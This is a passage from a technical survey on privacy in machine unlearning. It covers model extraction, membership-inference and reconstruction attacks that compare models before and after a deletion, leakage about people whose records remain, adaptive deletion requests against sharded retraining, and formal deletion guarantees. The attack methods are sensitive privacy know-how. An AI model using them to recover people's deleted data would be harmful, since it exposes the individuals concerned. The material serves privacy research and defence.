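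They are too optimistic in concluding that an attacker who knows the whole forget set cannot use it to distinguish the models if it has fewer records than the formula requires queries. The conclusion holds if the attacker can query each record only once, or if the system always repeats its first answer. But if the system samples a new label each time, as their analysis assumes, an attacker who needs 69 answers and has 25 records can query each record three times.

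### Do unlimited queries amount to having the weights?

An attacker with unlimited queries cannot always choose inputs that reveal the exact value of every weight, a question Golatkar and colleagues left open. In the model a·b·x, for example, setting (a, b) to (2, 0.5) or (1, 1) gives the same output for every x. Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, list similar changes for ordinary networks of ReLU neurons, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. Two such changes are reordering the neurons in a layer, and multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive constant while dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant. Neither affects the outputs, so both are "invisible to any black-box attack".

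Apart from such changes, an attacker can often recover nearly everything. Canales-Martínez and colleagues credit the mathematician Charles Fefferman with proving in 1994 that perfect knowledge of the outputs of a network with smooth sigmoid neurons determines its weights, up to trivial equivalences. The proof does not provide a practical way to find the weights. For ReLU networks, the same group developed a method in which the number of queries and the computing time grow only polynomially with the size of the network. On an image classifier with about 1.2 million weights, the step that had held back earlier attacks took about half an hour on a 256-core computer.

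Some later attacks work even when the interface returns only a label. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the attacker knows the layout of a convolutional network, the usual kind for images. Its attack recovered the layout exactly for every model tested, with either full scores or labels alone. An operator of such a network therefore cannot assume that hiding the weights will keep them secret from a patient attacker.

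The method of Canales-Martínez and colleagues, however, assumes that the attacker can make tiny changes to the inputs and read the outputs very precisely, and it does not work for smooth activation functions. *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (Chen, Klivans and Meka, 2021) proved that an efficient algorithm can learn any ReLU network with one hidden layer well enough to match its outputs closely on average. The copy need not have the same weights, so this is a weaker result than recovering them, and a close match on average can miss the few inputs where a deleted record still affects the output.

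Even a perfect reconstruction would omit whatever has no effect on the outputs, such as the disconnected features in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' construction.

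## What does comparing predictions before and after a deletion reveal?

Suppose a website publishes the sum of its users' numbers, which is 100. Alice asks the operator to delete her number, and the sum falls to 93. Recomputing the sum without her number would also give 93, so the unlearning is exact. But anyone who saw both sums can work out that her number was 7.

In *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning*, Gao, Garg and colleagues (2022) use the example of a published sum to show that a deletion can harm the privacy of the person who requests it. The sum before or after the deletion reveals little about any one number on its own if many of the numbers are unknown, but the two sums together reveal the deleted number exactly.

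Guarantees that compare an unlearned system with a retrained one leave out the original model, so, as Neel and colleagues point out, they do not limit what two releases reveal together. Extending them to cover both releases would not help if retraining remained the standard, because an operator who retrained would also have published 100 and then 93.

Making each release independent of the data does not protect deleted records either. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues describe an algorithm that first publishes a random string z. When someone deletes a record x, it publishes z ⊕ x. Each release alone is uniformly random, but XORing the two gives x, just as combining θ and M revealed Alice's bit.

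### Membership inference with two releases

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, built an attack on classifiers that tries to determine whether a particular record was in the original training data and has since been deleted. The attacker needs only black-box access to the models from before and after the deletion. The two models don't have to be online at the same time, because the attacker can save the original model's predictions.

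The attacker submits the record to both models and gets two lists of class probabilities. Chen and colleagues tried five ways of combining them. They joined the lists end to end and subtracted one from the other, each with and without first sorting the classes by the original model's confidence, and they also measured the Euclidean distance between the lists. A classifier then uses the result to decide whether the record was deleted.

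To train this classifier, the attacker builds shadow models, as in the attack by Shokri and colleagues, and retrains each one many times with one record removed. The removed records serve as examples of deletion, and records in neither training set serve as examples of non-deletion. Joining the lists worked better against overfitted models, and subtracting them worked better against models that did about as well on new data as on their training data.

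In the main tests, the operator retrained the model from scratch without one record. The table compares the attack with ordinary membership inference, which uses only the original model. An area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

| Dataset | Model | Training minus test accuracy (points) | AUC with the original model only | AUC with both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
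| Adult (incomes) | Decision tree | 1.9 | 0.497 | 0.882 |
| Adult (incomes) | Small neural network | 0.4 | 0.503 | 0.506 |
| Insta-NY | Logistic regression | 6.9 | 0.490 | 0.983 |
| MNIST | Convolutional network | 0.3 | 0.496 | 0.511 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | 38.3 | 0.548 | 0.719 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 46.5 | 0.630 | 0.881 |

The ordinary attack failed against logistic regression trained on Insta-NY, but comparing predictions from before and after deletion identified almost every deleted record. Chen and colleagues conclude that their comparison attack depends relatively little on overfitting. However, it barely beat guessing against two of the models tested, so an operator cannot predict how much a deletion will reveal from the gap between training and test accuracy alone.

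The attacker doesn't need data from the same source as the target's. An attack using shadow models trained on Insta-NY reached an AUC of 0.982 against logistic regression on another dataset, Insta-LA. Deleting records in groups gives some protection, because each record's effect is mixed with the others'. When the operator removed 0.2% of the records at once, the attack's AUC against logistic regression fell from 0.972 to 0.842.

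Chen and colleagues also tested four defences. Against logistic regression on Insta-NY, the attack had an AUC of about 0.97 without a defence. Publishing only the highest probability lowered it only to about 0.95, while publishing only the label lowered it to between 0.45 and 0.55. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's scores by a constant to make its probabilities less extreme, lowered it to between 0.61 and 0.65. Training both models with differential privacy lowered it to between 0.48 and 0.52.

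These figures come from one attack, and a better one might get around some of the defences. An attacker who sees exact probabilities can undo temperature scaling, apart from a constant factor, by taking logarithms. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can sometimes reconstruct much of the probability information from labels alone. Gao and colleagues object more generally that stopping these attacks is far from stopping every possible attack, and that doing the latter requires a definition and a proof.

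### Which record did the operator delete?

Gao and colleagues define deletion inference as a game between an adversary and a challenger, who plays the operator:

1. The challenger draws a dataset, picks two of its records at random and shows them to the adversary.
2. The challenger trains a model on the dataset, and the adversary queries it.
3. The challenger chooses one of the two records at random and deletes it.
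4. The adversary queries the new model, with no further access to the old one, and guesses which record is gone.

The system is ρ-insecure if some efficient adversary wins with probability at least ρ. Guessing wins half the time.

Their attack measures how much the model's loss on each record rose after the deletion, and guesses that the record with the larger rise was deleted. If training always finds the parameters with the lowest total loss, the loss on the deleted record cannot fall. The new model has the lowest possible total loss on the remaining records, so that total cannot be higher than it was under the old model. The old model had the lowest possible total loss on all the records, so the loss on the deleted record must rise by at least as much as the total for the others falls.

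For example, the mean of 0, 0 and 3 is 1, and deleting the 3 moves the mean to 0. The squared error on the deleted number rises from 4 to 9, while the total for the other two falls from 2 to 0.

With full retraining, the attack identified the deleted record 99.8% of the time for linear regression on two datasets of about 500 records each. For neural networks on the same datasets, it succeeded 80% and 72% of the time. On 5,000 MNIST images, it succeeded 73% of the time for logistic regression and 63% for a neural network. This adversary has an easier task than Chen and colleagues' attacker because it knows that exactly one of two records was deleted.

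### Recovering the record itself

In the reconstruction version of the game, the adversary queries the model before and after the deletion. It must then produce the deleted record, or something within a set distance of it, without seeing any candidates.

Gao and colleagues tested this comparison on a nearest-neighbour classifier that identifies the language of a handwritten symbol. The adversary submits its own collection of symbols before and after the deletion and keeps those whose label changed. A label can change only if the deleted image was the symbol's nearest neighbour, so taking the majority value of each pixel across the kept symbols gives a picture similar to that image. The attack reconstructed 40 of 100 deleted images. The operator had removed each image from the store correctly, so the full-state guarantee held throughout.

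They also attacked a trigram language model, which predicts each word from counts of the two words before it. Three-word phrases that become less likely after a deletion must come from the deleted sentence, and an adversary can chain the overlapping phrases together. The attack recovered the whole sentence in the right order in 97.3% of trials.

The trigram attack requires the probability of every possible three-word phrase. With a vocabulary of 10,001 words, that takes about a trillion queries to each release, which no ordinary interface would allow. Neural language models don't store counts of three-word phrases, so the attack's success rate doesn't measure how exposed they are.

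An adversary who already knows most of a record may need only two queries, one before its deletion and one after, to estimate the rest. Suppose the adversary knows the features of Alice's house but not its price, and the model's estimate moves from ŷ to ŷ′ when the operator deletes her record. The true price probably lies beyond ŷ, in the direction away from ŷ′, because her record had been pulling the estimate towards that price. The adversary therefore guesses ŷ + λ(ŷ − ŷ′), where λ sets how far beyond ŷ to go. If the estimate falls from 20 to 19.9 and λ = 17.5, the guess is 21.75. On Boston house prices, this attack had an average error of 7.1, compared with 21.9 for the better of the two models' own estimates. Gao and colleagues chose the best λ for each dataset with hindsight, whereas a real adversary would have to estimate it from similar data.

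### Exact reconstruction from linear models

The attack in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Bertran, Tang and colleagues, 2024) needs the model's parameters before and after the deletion and public data from the same distribution as the training data, but none of the training records.

Let β⁺ and β⁻ be the coefficients of a linear regression before and after the operator deletes a record with features x and outcome y. Let X be the matrix of all the original features and C = XᵀX + λI, where λ is now the strength of the penalty on large coefficients. Subtracting the equations that determine the two models gives

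C(β⁺ − β⁻) = (y − xᵀβ⁻) · x.

The bracket is a single number, the new model's error on the deleted record, so multiplying the change in coefficients by C gives the record's features up to an unknown scale factor. If the model has an intercept, one of those features always equals 1, and the attacker can divide the result by its entry for that feature to recover the scale.

Suppose three people have feature values of 0, 2 and 4 and outcomes of 0, 0 and 12, and there is no penalty. The best-fitting line is 3x − 2. Deleting the third person's data makes the line flat at zero, so the coefficients before and after differ by (3, −2). C has rows (20, 6) and (6, 3), and multiplying it by this difference gives (48, 12). Dividing 48 by 12 gives 4, the third person's feature value.

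The attacker has to estimate C from public data, which introduces some error, but the reconstructions were still almost perfect on income data from three American states. An ordinary membership inference attack on a single linear model did little better than guessing on the same data. Bertran and colleagues extend the method to logistic regression and other losses by approximating the change with a Newton step, but these reconstructions are less exact.

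Hiding the parameters of a linear regression would not protect it if its predictions are precise. Queries at x = 0 and x = 1 reveal the intercept and slope of the line in the example, and a model with d features needs only d + 1 suitable queries. A black-box adversary could then carry out the same attack.

### People who did not ask for deletion

Deletions can also reveal information about the people whose data stay. Chen and colleagues found only a small effect when the operator deleted a single record from Insta-NY, with an AUC below 0.6 for the remaining records.

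*Dual-View Inference Attack* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) considers an adversary who requests the deletions and so knows when to query the model. When the researchers removed 5% of the training images from a CIFAR-10 classifier, its predictions typically changed less on retained images than on images outside its training set, probably because it had memorised the retained ones. Their attack therefore identifies retained records from the change in the model's confidence. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that using the models from both before and after deletion improved attack accuracy on retained data by up to 12% over an attack on one model.

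Xue and colleagues also state a theorem that a second release adds information about membership if and only if the size of the change is distributed differently for members and non-members. This is not true in general. Suppose the original model gives members a confidence of 1 and non-members 0.6, and the new model halves both. The changes are 0.5 and 0.3, but the second release adds no information about membership because the first was enough to tell the groups apart.

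Cohen, Kohen and colleagues show that the harm to people whose data remains can be much worse. Suppose an operator publishes the median of 23 numbers: ten 0s, twelve 1s and Bob's number, which is either 1/4 or 3/4. The median is the 12th smallest number, which is 1 whatever Bob's number is. Alice, whose number is 1, then has it deleted. With 22 numbers left, the operator's rule takes the 11th smallest as the median, which is Bob's number, so Alice learns it by deleting her own.

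A similar attack works on k-means clustering, which divides data into groups and publishes the average of each. An attacker who deletes their own points can shift the boundary so that someone else's point moves into another group. If a group of five points with average 2 becomes a group of four with average 1.5, the point that moved was 5 × 2 − 4 × 1.5 = 4. In simulations with two groups on a line, Cohen, Kohen and colleagues could work out the group sizes from the averages and recover other people's points several times in a run.

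One could object that an exact median is not private even before any deletion, since it always reveals somebody's number. Theorem 1.1 of the same paper answers this objection. It states that there is a task with two properties:

- A differentially private algorithm can solve the task once, with high probability, on any dataset. Its ε and δ shrink towards zero as the dataset grows.
- If the operator solves the task again after each deletion, an attacker who controls ω(1) records can delete them one by one and reconstruct almost the entire dataset from the answers.

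Here ω(1) means a number that grows without limit as the dataset grows, however slowly. The share of records the attacker controls can therefore shrink toward zero.

In the proof, each record is either a number or a star, and the count of stars determines which batch of questions about the numbers the operator must answer approximately. One batch of noisy answers reveals little, but the attacker can delete their own stars to make the operator answer every batch. An earlier theorem shows how to reconstruct nearly all the numbers from that many sufficiently accurate answers. The attack works against any algorithm that keeps solving the task, even if each answer is differentially private on its own.

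The theorem establishes that matching retraining cannot by itself protect the people who remain. But the task is artificial, and the theorem doesn't show that ordinary models leak this much. The basic version also uses a larger δ than is usual in differential privacy, and a smaller δ requires the attacker to control more records.

### Protecting the undeleted

Cohen, Kohen and colleagues propose a definition for this purpose. Let A(D) be the first release and A(D, y₁, …, yᵢ) the release after the operator has deleted the records y₁ to yᵢ. They call an algorithm k-undeleted-safe if a single simulator, Sim, meets the following condition for all datasets D of a given size and all sequences y₁, …, y_k′ of at most k distinct records to delete from D:

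Sim(A(D), y₁, …, y_k′) ≈ (A(D), A(D, y₁), …, A(D, y₁, …, y_k′)).

The symbol ≈ can stand for (ε, δ)-indistinguishability or another measure of closeness. The simulator receives only the first release and the deleted records. If it can reproduce all the later releases, they reveal nothing more about the people whose records remain. Stronger versions let the attacker choose the order of deletions, or which records to take over, in response to what the operator publishes.

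The published sum satisfies the definition, because anyone who knows the first sum of 100 and the deleted 7 can subtract to get 93. The median does not satisfy it, because nobody can work out Bob's number from a median of 1 and a deleted 1.

The definition does not protect the deleted records or limit what the first release reveals, so an operator may want to make that release differentially private. Suppose the operator adds noise to the true sum, 100, and publishes 101.3. When Alice leaves, the operator subtracts her 7 and publishes 94.3. The same noise still protects everyone who stayed, however many people leave. Retraining would protect them less, because it draws fresh noise for each release. An attacker who deleted 99 records of their own could add the known values back and average the 100 noisy sums to reduce the noise to a tenth.

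Alice's 7 is still completely exposed. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues accept this because she can weigh the risk before she asks for deletion, but the people whose data remains don't have that choice.

### Differential privacy across releases

An operator who wants to protect Alice as well can make the releases jointly differentially private. In Neel and colleagues' method, each published model is (ε, δ)-differentially private, and the models released before and after a deletion are jointly (2ε, 2δ)-differentially private. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, including Alice's record can raise the probability of any outcome for the two releases to at most about 7.4 times what it would be without her record, plus 0.00002. This limits every attack that compares the two releases, including attacks on people whose records were not deleted.

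The bound depends on fresh noise at each deletion. Neel and colleagues point out that methods with random training but deterministic deletion lack this property. For example, subtracting 7 from a noisy sum adds no new noise.

The protection weakens with each release. Adding up the losses in the same way over ten releases gives 10ε, which at ε = 1 raises the factor from 7.4 to about 22,000. To keep the total fixed, the operator has to add more noise to each release. For sums, Cohen, Kohen and colleagues cite a proof that the error must grow at least in proportion to log k over k deletions. If the operator instead subtracts deleted values from one noisy sum, the error does not grow. No method can solve the task in their theorem with useful accuracy while staying private after every deletion.

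Gao and colleagues suggest a weaker form of deletion-as-compliance, in which outsiders may notice a deletion but cannot tell which of two records was deleted. Differential privacy achieves this, and they hope that methods that need less computation can too. An exact sum still fails, because totals of 93 and 95 correspond to deleting different records.

### Does the earlier release count?

Chourasia and Shah (2022), in *Forget Unlearning*, exclude before-and-after attacks from their definition of deletion. They argue in a footnote that the right to be forgotten does not cover these attacks, because they rely on information published before the request. Their adversary sees only what the operator releases afterwards. This limit is reasonable because an operator cannot make outsiders forget an answer they have saved. But the operator does choose what to publish next, and someone who saved the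 100 can work out Alice's number only once the operator publishes the 93.

*Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) makes the more practical assumption that operators will take the original model offline as soon as they update it, so attackers can never compare the two. But an attacker who queried the old model with Alice's record before it went offline can still compare its prediction with the new model's. People who request deletion may also want access to both models to check that the operator complied. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) describes this conflict for language models, where a change large enough to prove deletion can also reveal to users that the deleted text was in the training data. It proposes hiding the change from ordinary queries.

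Neither argument applies to Bob. His number was not public before Alice's request, and someone who never saw the first median could learn his number from the second.

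## Does the guarantee last when deletions and releases continue?

Suppose an adversary starts watching only after Alice's deletion and saves every release from then on. The full-state guarantee covers the whole sequence with the same ε and δ if the operator keeps no hidden state and other people's requests don't depend on Alice's record, because every later release is then post-processing of the state right after the deletion. Real systems can violate either condition.

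### Requests that respond to earlier releases

Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, imagine that Alice tries a new language model and sees no reason to leave. A few weeks and several updates later, the model starts repeating her personal information, so she asks for deletion. Her request is adaptive, meaning it depends on what the operator has already released. They note that definitions that ignore such requests remain popular.

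Gupta and colleagues model the process as a series of rounds. The operator trains a model and publishes something, such as predictions. A "requester", who stands for all the users together, sees everything published so far and chooses the next record to delete or add. The operator updates the model, publishes again, and the next round begins. Unlearning satisfies their (α, β, γ) guarantee if, with probability at least 1 − γ over the requests u, every set E of models satisfies

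Pr[unlearned model ∈ E | u] ≤ e^α · Pr[retrained model ∈ E] + β.

A method can meet this condition perfectly for requests fixed in advance and fail it for adaptive ones. The main example is SISA, a method by Bourtoule and colleagues. It splits the data at random into groups called shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. To delete a record, the operator retrains only the model whose shard contains it. If the requests don't depend on how the data were split, the result has exactly the same distribution as full retraining.

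In Gupta and colleagues' simplest counterexample, the dataset contains every record twice and there are three shards. Each shard's model returns a record's label if it trained on that record and "unknown" otherwise. The majority vote is right only when the two copies are in different shards, which happens two-thirds of the time. The requester deletes every record that the system labels correctly, so the system mislabels all the remaining ones. Retraining would split the remaining data again and label about two-thirds of it correctly. If 20 pairs remain, the chance that a new split mislabels them all is about one in 3.5 billion.

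The operator draws the split once, during training, and keeps using it. The deletion requests reveal information about the split, so the split no longer has its original distribution conditional on those requests. This attack needs only labels, so a black-box adversary can carry it out. Gupta and colleagues found a similar effect with 1,000 MNIST images of zeros and ones when the requester deleted 200 or more correctly labelled images. They chose the accuracy cutoff that showed the largest difference from retraining, so the reported p ≤ 0.05 somewhat overstates the significance.

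They also attacked ensembles of convolutional networks whose parameters were public. The requester guessed that each image belonged to the shard whose model was most confident in the correct label, using confidence as membership inference does. The requester then deleted the images that seemed to belong to half of the shards. After full retraining, the models for those shards would be less accurate than the others in 50% of trials.

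| Dataset | Shards | Correct guesses of the shard | Trials in which the targeted models were less accurate (95% interval) | Accuracy after deletion | Accuracy with enough noise to stop the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 65.5% | 95–99% | 44.8% | 39.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 30.3% | 89–95% | 50.7% | 45.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2 | 59.7% | 98–100% | 82.6% | 76.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 24.8% | 82–90% | 84.9% | 81.0% |
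| MNIST | 2 | 54.0% | 93–98% | 96.2% | 94.9% |
| MNIST | 6 | 20.1% | 85–92% | 97.3% | 91.3% |

On MNIST with two shards, the requester guessed the shard correctly only 54% of the time, but that was enough for the attack to work. The last column shows the accuracy after Gupta and colleagues added enough noise to the gradients during training that the attack no longer gave a detectable result. Stopping a better attack might take more noise.

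### Hiding the random numbers

Gupta and colleagues' remedy is to publish predictions with differential privacy, but applied to the system's random numbers instead of its training records. Let r be the m independent random draws made at training, such as one for each shard. Their Theorem 3.1 assumes that everything published so far is (ε, δ)-differentially private in r, with ε at most 1/2 and δ below ε. If unlearning satisfies (α, β, γ) for requests fixed in advance, it then satisfies (α′, β′, γ′) for adaptive requests, where

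α′ = α + ε′, β′ = β·e^ε′ + √δ′, γ′ = γ + √δ′,

ε′ = O(ε²m + m√(δ/ε)) and δ′ = e^(−ε²m) + O(m√(δ/ε)).

The proof treats r as if it were drawn after the requests arrive, from its distribution given those requests. The requests are post-processing of what the operator published, so they reveal little about r, and this distribution is close to the original one. Replacing it with the original distribution removes the dependence between r and the requests, so the earlier guarantee applies, weakened only by ε′ and δ′.

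To keep √δ′ below 0.01, ε²m must be at least 9.2. But α′ also depends on ε²m, and if the constant hidden by the O notation is 1, the factor e^α′ is then about 10,000. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem will not give useful parameters in most realistic settings.

The remedy also limits the number of queries. If each prediction uses up ε₀ of the privacy budget, the operator can answer about ε²/(8ε₀² ln(1/δ)) queries before having to retrain everything with new random numbers. With ε = 0.5, δ = 10⁻¹⁰ and ε₀ = 0.01, the limit is 13 queries. Lowering ε₀ to 0.001 raises the limit to 1,357, but makes the vote so noisy that the operator needs thousands of models for a reliable majority.

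Some methods don't need this protection. Gupta and colleagues point out that adaptive requests cannot exploit a method that is deterministic or draws all its random numbers after the request. Descent-to-Delete for strongly convex losses is an example, because it adds fresh noise before each release.

### When exact retraining still reveals the record

Chourasia and Shah argue that even a guarantee for adaptive requests is not enough. Suppose an operator publishes the sum of a database that is either {−2, −1, 2} or {−2, 1, 2}. If the sum is negative, everyone with a negative number asks for deletion, and otherwise everyone with a positive number does. The first database sums to −1 and shrinks to {2}, while the second sums to 1 and shrinks to {−2}.

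The operator recomputes the sum exactly and publishes 2 or −2. Someone who knows how people react, but never saw the first sum or the requests, can tell from this one number whether the database used to contain −1 or 1. Retraining cannot prevent this leak, because the retain set now depends on the deleted record.

Their Theorem 3.1 extends this to adaptive unlearning in general. There is a training and unlearning method with ε = δ = 0, even for adaptive requests, and a requester who looks at only one earlier release, for which the following attack works. An adversary who sees only the release made right after a deletion at step i > 3 can identify the deleted record with probability at least 1 − (1/2)^(i−3), which is at least 99.2% at step 10.

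The method in the proof publishes the median of an odd number of distinct values, and that median is Alice's value. The requester sees it and replaces randomly chosen records of other people with copies of it. Once the requester has replaced at least one larger and one smaller value, removing Alice's own record does not change the median.

This attack is weak in practice, since a requester who saw the first median could just tell the adversary what it was. Under deletion-as-control, the operator would not be at fault, because the copies come from other people. Chourasia and Shah also describe a more worrying case that requires no collusion. If a model exposes one member of a minority group, many others in the group may ask for deletion, and the group's absence from the next model can then reveal that the exposed person belonged to it. They don't measure the size of this effect.

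### A small leak in every release

Hidden state can expose a deleted record even when nobody reacts to earlier releases. In the two-weight example, continued training exposed the record in one step, but the later release failed its guarantee. Chourasia and Shah consider a case in which every release meets its guarantee.

According to their Theorem 3.2, for every ε > 0 there is a method that satisfies (ε, 0)-unlearning for requests fixed in advance, and yet lets an adversary who sees only the releases after a deletion identify the deleted record. In the proof, the operator publishes how many people have some property, such as a disease. The operator also secretly counts how many deleted records had it. Release j is

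current count + (secret count)/j + Laplace noise of scale 1/ε.

The middle term is always between 0 and 1, so the noise hides it well enough for each release to pass. Changing whether Alice had the disease shifts release j by 1/j, which can change the log odds by up to ε/j. The sum of ε/j over all later releases is infinite.

But that sum is a worst case and doesn't show that the adversary succeeds. The average evidence from release j, measured by the KL divergence, is at most ε²/(2j²), and these bounds add up to less than 0.83ε². At ε = 0.1, Pinsker's inequality then limits the adversary's advantage to about 0.064 for any number of releases, so the proof doesn't establish the theorem.

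The example works if the operator adds Alice's bit itself, 0 or 1, to every release instead of a shrinking fraction of it. At ε = 0.1, one release gives an adversary who knows the true count an advantage of only 0.049. But the noise averages out, and after 10,000 releases the adversary can identify the bit with 99.98% accuracy. To leak every deleted record, the operator can add the sum of all deleted bits, with the k-th divided by 2^k, which keeps the amount added between 0 and 1.

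Chourasia and Shah's conclusion that methods with hidden state cannot be trusted is too sweeping. In Descent-to-Delete with a strongly convex loss, later updates shrink any remaining trace of Alice's record in the secret model. In the earlier example of estimating a mean, the trace shrinks by a factor of 32 per request. Evidence grows with the square of the trace, so all the later releases together add less than 0.1% to what the first one reveals.

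Operators can also keep hidden state and certify all the releases jointly. In the analysis by Shang and colleagues, covering T releases together takes √T times as much noise as covering one, or about 17 times as much for 300 deletions, if the secret model is equally far from the retrained model in both cases. For this stronger guarantee, they use an extra Newton step to bring the secret model closer to the retrained one, which keeps the noise small enough for the published model to remain accurate.

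### A definition that does not refer to retraining

Chourasia and Shah's own definition forbids hidden state and drops retraining as the standard. The operator may keep the current database, but must publish every model it uses for the next update. Closeness is measured by the Rényi divergence of order q > 1,

R_q(P‖Q) = (1/(q − 1)) · ln E_Q[(P/Q)^q],

which approaches the KL divergence as q falls to 1 and limits the largest probability ratio as q grows. Let θᵢ be the model published when the operator deletes a record at step i, and let D₀′ be the original database with that record replaced. The method satisfies (q, ε)-data-deletion if, for every requester and every step i, there is a randomised map π such that, for every original database,

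R_q(θᵢ ‖ π(D₀′)) ≤ ε.

The map can be anything that does not use the deleted record. If requests are fixed in advance, it can be retraining. It can also be a rule that always returns the same untrained model, so replacing the model with an untrained one counts as deleting the record, though the result is useless. Definitions based on retraining would exclude this case.

Theorem 4.1 of the same paper limits the advantage of any membership inference attack on the deleted record to √(2ε), which is 0.1 at ε = 0.005. As q tends to infinity, the limit is e^ε − 1 if that is smaller. Chourasia and Shah state the theorem for an adversary who sees every release from the deletion onwards.

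### Why the remaining records need privacy too

If other people can react to a record before its deletion, the operator has to protect their data as well. Suppose a database holds one bit each from Alice, Bob and Carol, and each release is the majority bit, flipped with probability 45%. Bob has 0 and Carol has 1, so the majority is Alice's bit, and the first release gives an advantage of 0.1 in guessing it. Bob and Carol change their bits to match that release, and then the operator replaces Alice's bit. The next release still matches her old bit with probability 0.55² + 0.45² = 50.5%, an advantage of 0.01.

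Chourasia and Shah's Theorem 4.5 uses the same mechanism. Suppose an attacker can recognise a record in the first model and a remaining record in the updated model, each with an advantage above δ. Then some requester can combine the two into an attack on the deleted record with an advantage above δ². An unlearning method therefore can't fully protect deleted records unless it also protects the remaining ones.

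The example also shows that the √(2ε) limit can fail if releases continue. With q = 2, this system meets the definition with ε of about 0.0001 against requesters who see one earlier release, so the limit is about 0.014. But if Bob's and Carol's bits don't change and the operator keeps publishing, an adversary can average the releases to find the majority. Because the majority equals the first release, the adversary gains an advantage of 0.1 in guessing Alice's bit. The proof of Theorem 4.1 assumes that later models contain no more information about the deleted record than the first model after the deletion. This is true if requests don't depend on that record, but not if other people have copied information about it into their own records.

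Conversely, Theorem 4.3 shows how privacy for the remaining records helps. If a method satisfies data-deletion with ε_dd for requests fixed in advance, and Rényi differential privacy with ε_dp for the records it keeps, its data-deletion parameter becomes ε_dd + p·ε_dp when requesters see p earlier releases. With ε_dd = 0.01 and ε_dp = 0.1, one release gives 0.11. After 20 releases the total is 2.01, and the limit on the adversary's advantage is above 1, the largest value the advantage can take.

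Noisy gradient descent can provide both properties, because the noise that protects current records also erases traces of deleted ones. For smooth convex losses with a quadratic penalty, Chourasia and Shah prove that 4κ·ln(ε_dp/ε_dd) steps per request are enough to guarantee data deletion when the requests are fixed in advance. Here κ measures how unevenly the loss curves. With κ = 10, ε_dp = 1 and ε_dd = 0.01, each request takes 185 steps, however many records the operator deletes at once. Keeping the model accurate may take more steps if the batch is large.

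### Is the definition too strict?

Cohen, Kohen and colleagues object that the definition rules out exact sums and public message boards. Suppose Alice posts a message on a board. If it mentions Bob, a requester has Bob's post removed, and otherwise Carol's. Alice then deletes her message. The remaining posts still reveal whether she mentioned Bob, so no map that lacks her message can reproduce them. In the original version Alice deletes her message first, but the definition tests the board at the moment of her deletion, so the other removal has to come before it. An exact sum fails for the same reason, as in the earlier example of the database {−2, −1, 2}.

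The objection is sound for message boards, which exist so that people can read and react to each other's posts. An operator who removes Alice's message has done what she asked, and shouldn't have to undo everything other people did after reading it. The objection is weaker for a model trained on thousands of people's records, because the operator can usually add noise and still have a useful model, and few users expect their records to influence anyone else's decisions.

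### Long sequences of deletions

Recent methods for long sequences of deletion requests mostly assume that the requests aren't adaptive. In *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees*, Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026) require that people make their requests independently of one another and of released models, that the operator keeps no hidden state, and that each new release replaces the last.

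Benarroch and colleagues also change the reference that each release is compared with. If the reference is a model retrained without any of the deleted records, the two training sets grow further apart with each request, so the operator needs more noise or more computation. They instead use a run in which only the group now being deleted never took part, while earlier deletions happened as they actually did. After the deletion, both runs apply the same updates to the same data, so the guarantee for that group lasts through all later releases. For smooth, strongly convex losses, the noise and the drop in accuracy stay bounded however many requests arrive.

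They tested this on 279,306 handwritten digits from 2,480 writers, using logistic regression on features from a pretrained network. The operator deleted 100 writers one after another, with ε = 0.5 for each. Accuracy started at 88.4%. It averaged 81.0% with 5 gradient steps per request and 87.4% with 51, while retraining took 200 steps and gave 88.3%. When the operator deleted single records, the new method needed 5 steps per request, and Descent-to-Delete needed about 340 for similar accuracy. But Descent-to-Delete's guarantee covers all the deleted records together, while the new method's guarantees each cover one group and don't combine into one.

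Certifying each deletion request separately can fail to protect a user whose data is deleted over several requests. Benarroch and colleagues planted 16 copies of a mislabelled image as one user's data and attacked the final model after that data was deleted. The certificate's limit on the attacker's advantage was about 0.12. The advantage was about 0.06 when the operator deleted all the copies in one request, but about 0.35 when the operator split them into eight requests and certified each separately. A black-box attack using only the model's loss had the same AUC, which rose from 0.54 with one request to 0.74 with eight. For an ordinary writer, the attack stayed within the certificate's limit even with eight requests.

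The operator can avoid this by treating related requests as one group or certifying them jointly, but it has to know which requests are related. Grouping one user's records is easy, but grouping requests from different people is harder, as in Cianfarani and Cohen's example of a guild of romance authors who vote to withdraw all their books. If the members send their requests separately, the operator may never learn of the vote.

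## Can tests that see only predictions show that a model has forgotten?

Most unlearning methods for deep networks either have no proof that they work or have one whose assumptions fail for real networks. Researchers therefore test these methods, usually by querying the unlearned model. A test can show that a method failed, but showing that it worked is much harder, because a test covers only the queries, models and attacks that the tester tried.

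### Comparing two groups of models

Liu and colleagues propose a test for an agent that learns a series of tasks and later has to forget some of them. They put five models with different random seeds through the whole series, including the forgetting, and five more through the same series without the forgotten tasks. They then give all ten models test images from the forgotten tasks and measure how much the predicted probabilities differ.

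Their measure is the Jensen–Shannon distance. For two lists of class probabilities P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2, it is the square root of

½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

With base-2 logarithms, the distance runs from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists that give no probability to any of the same classes. Some of the published distances are as high as 1.27, so Liu and colleagues must have used another scale, but a constant factor would cancel out of the two scores they calculate:

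- The JS-ratio is |across − within| / within. "Within" is the average distance between two models that never saw the task, and "across" is the average distance between one of those and an unlearned model.
- The in-range rate is the share of "across" distances that are no larger than the largest "within" distance.

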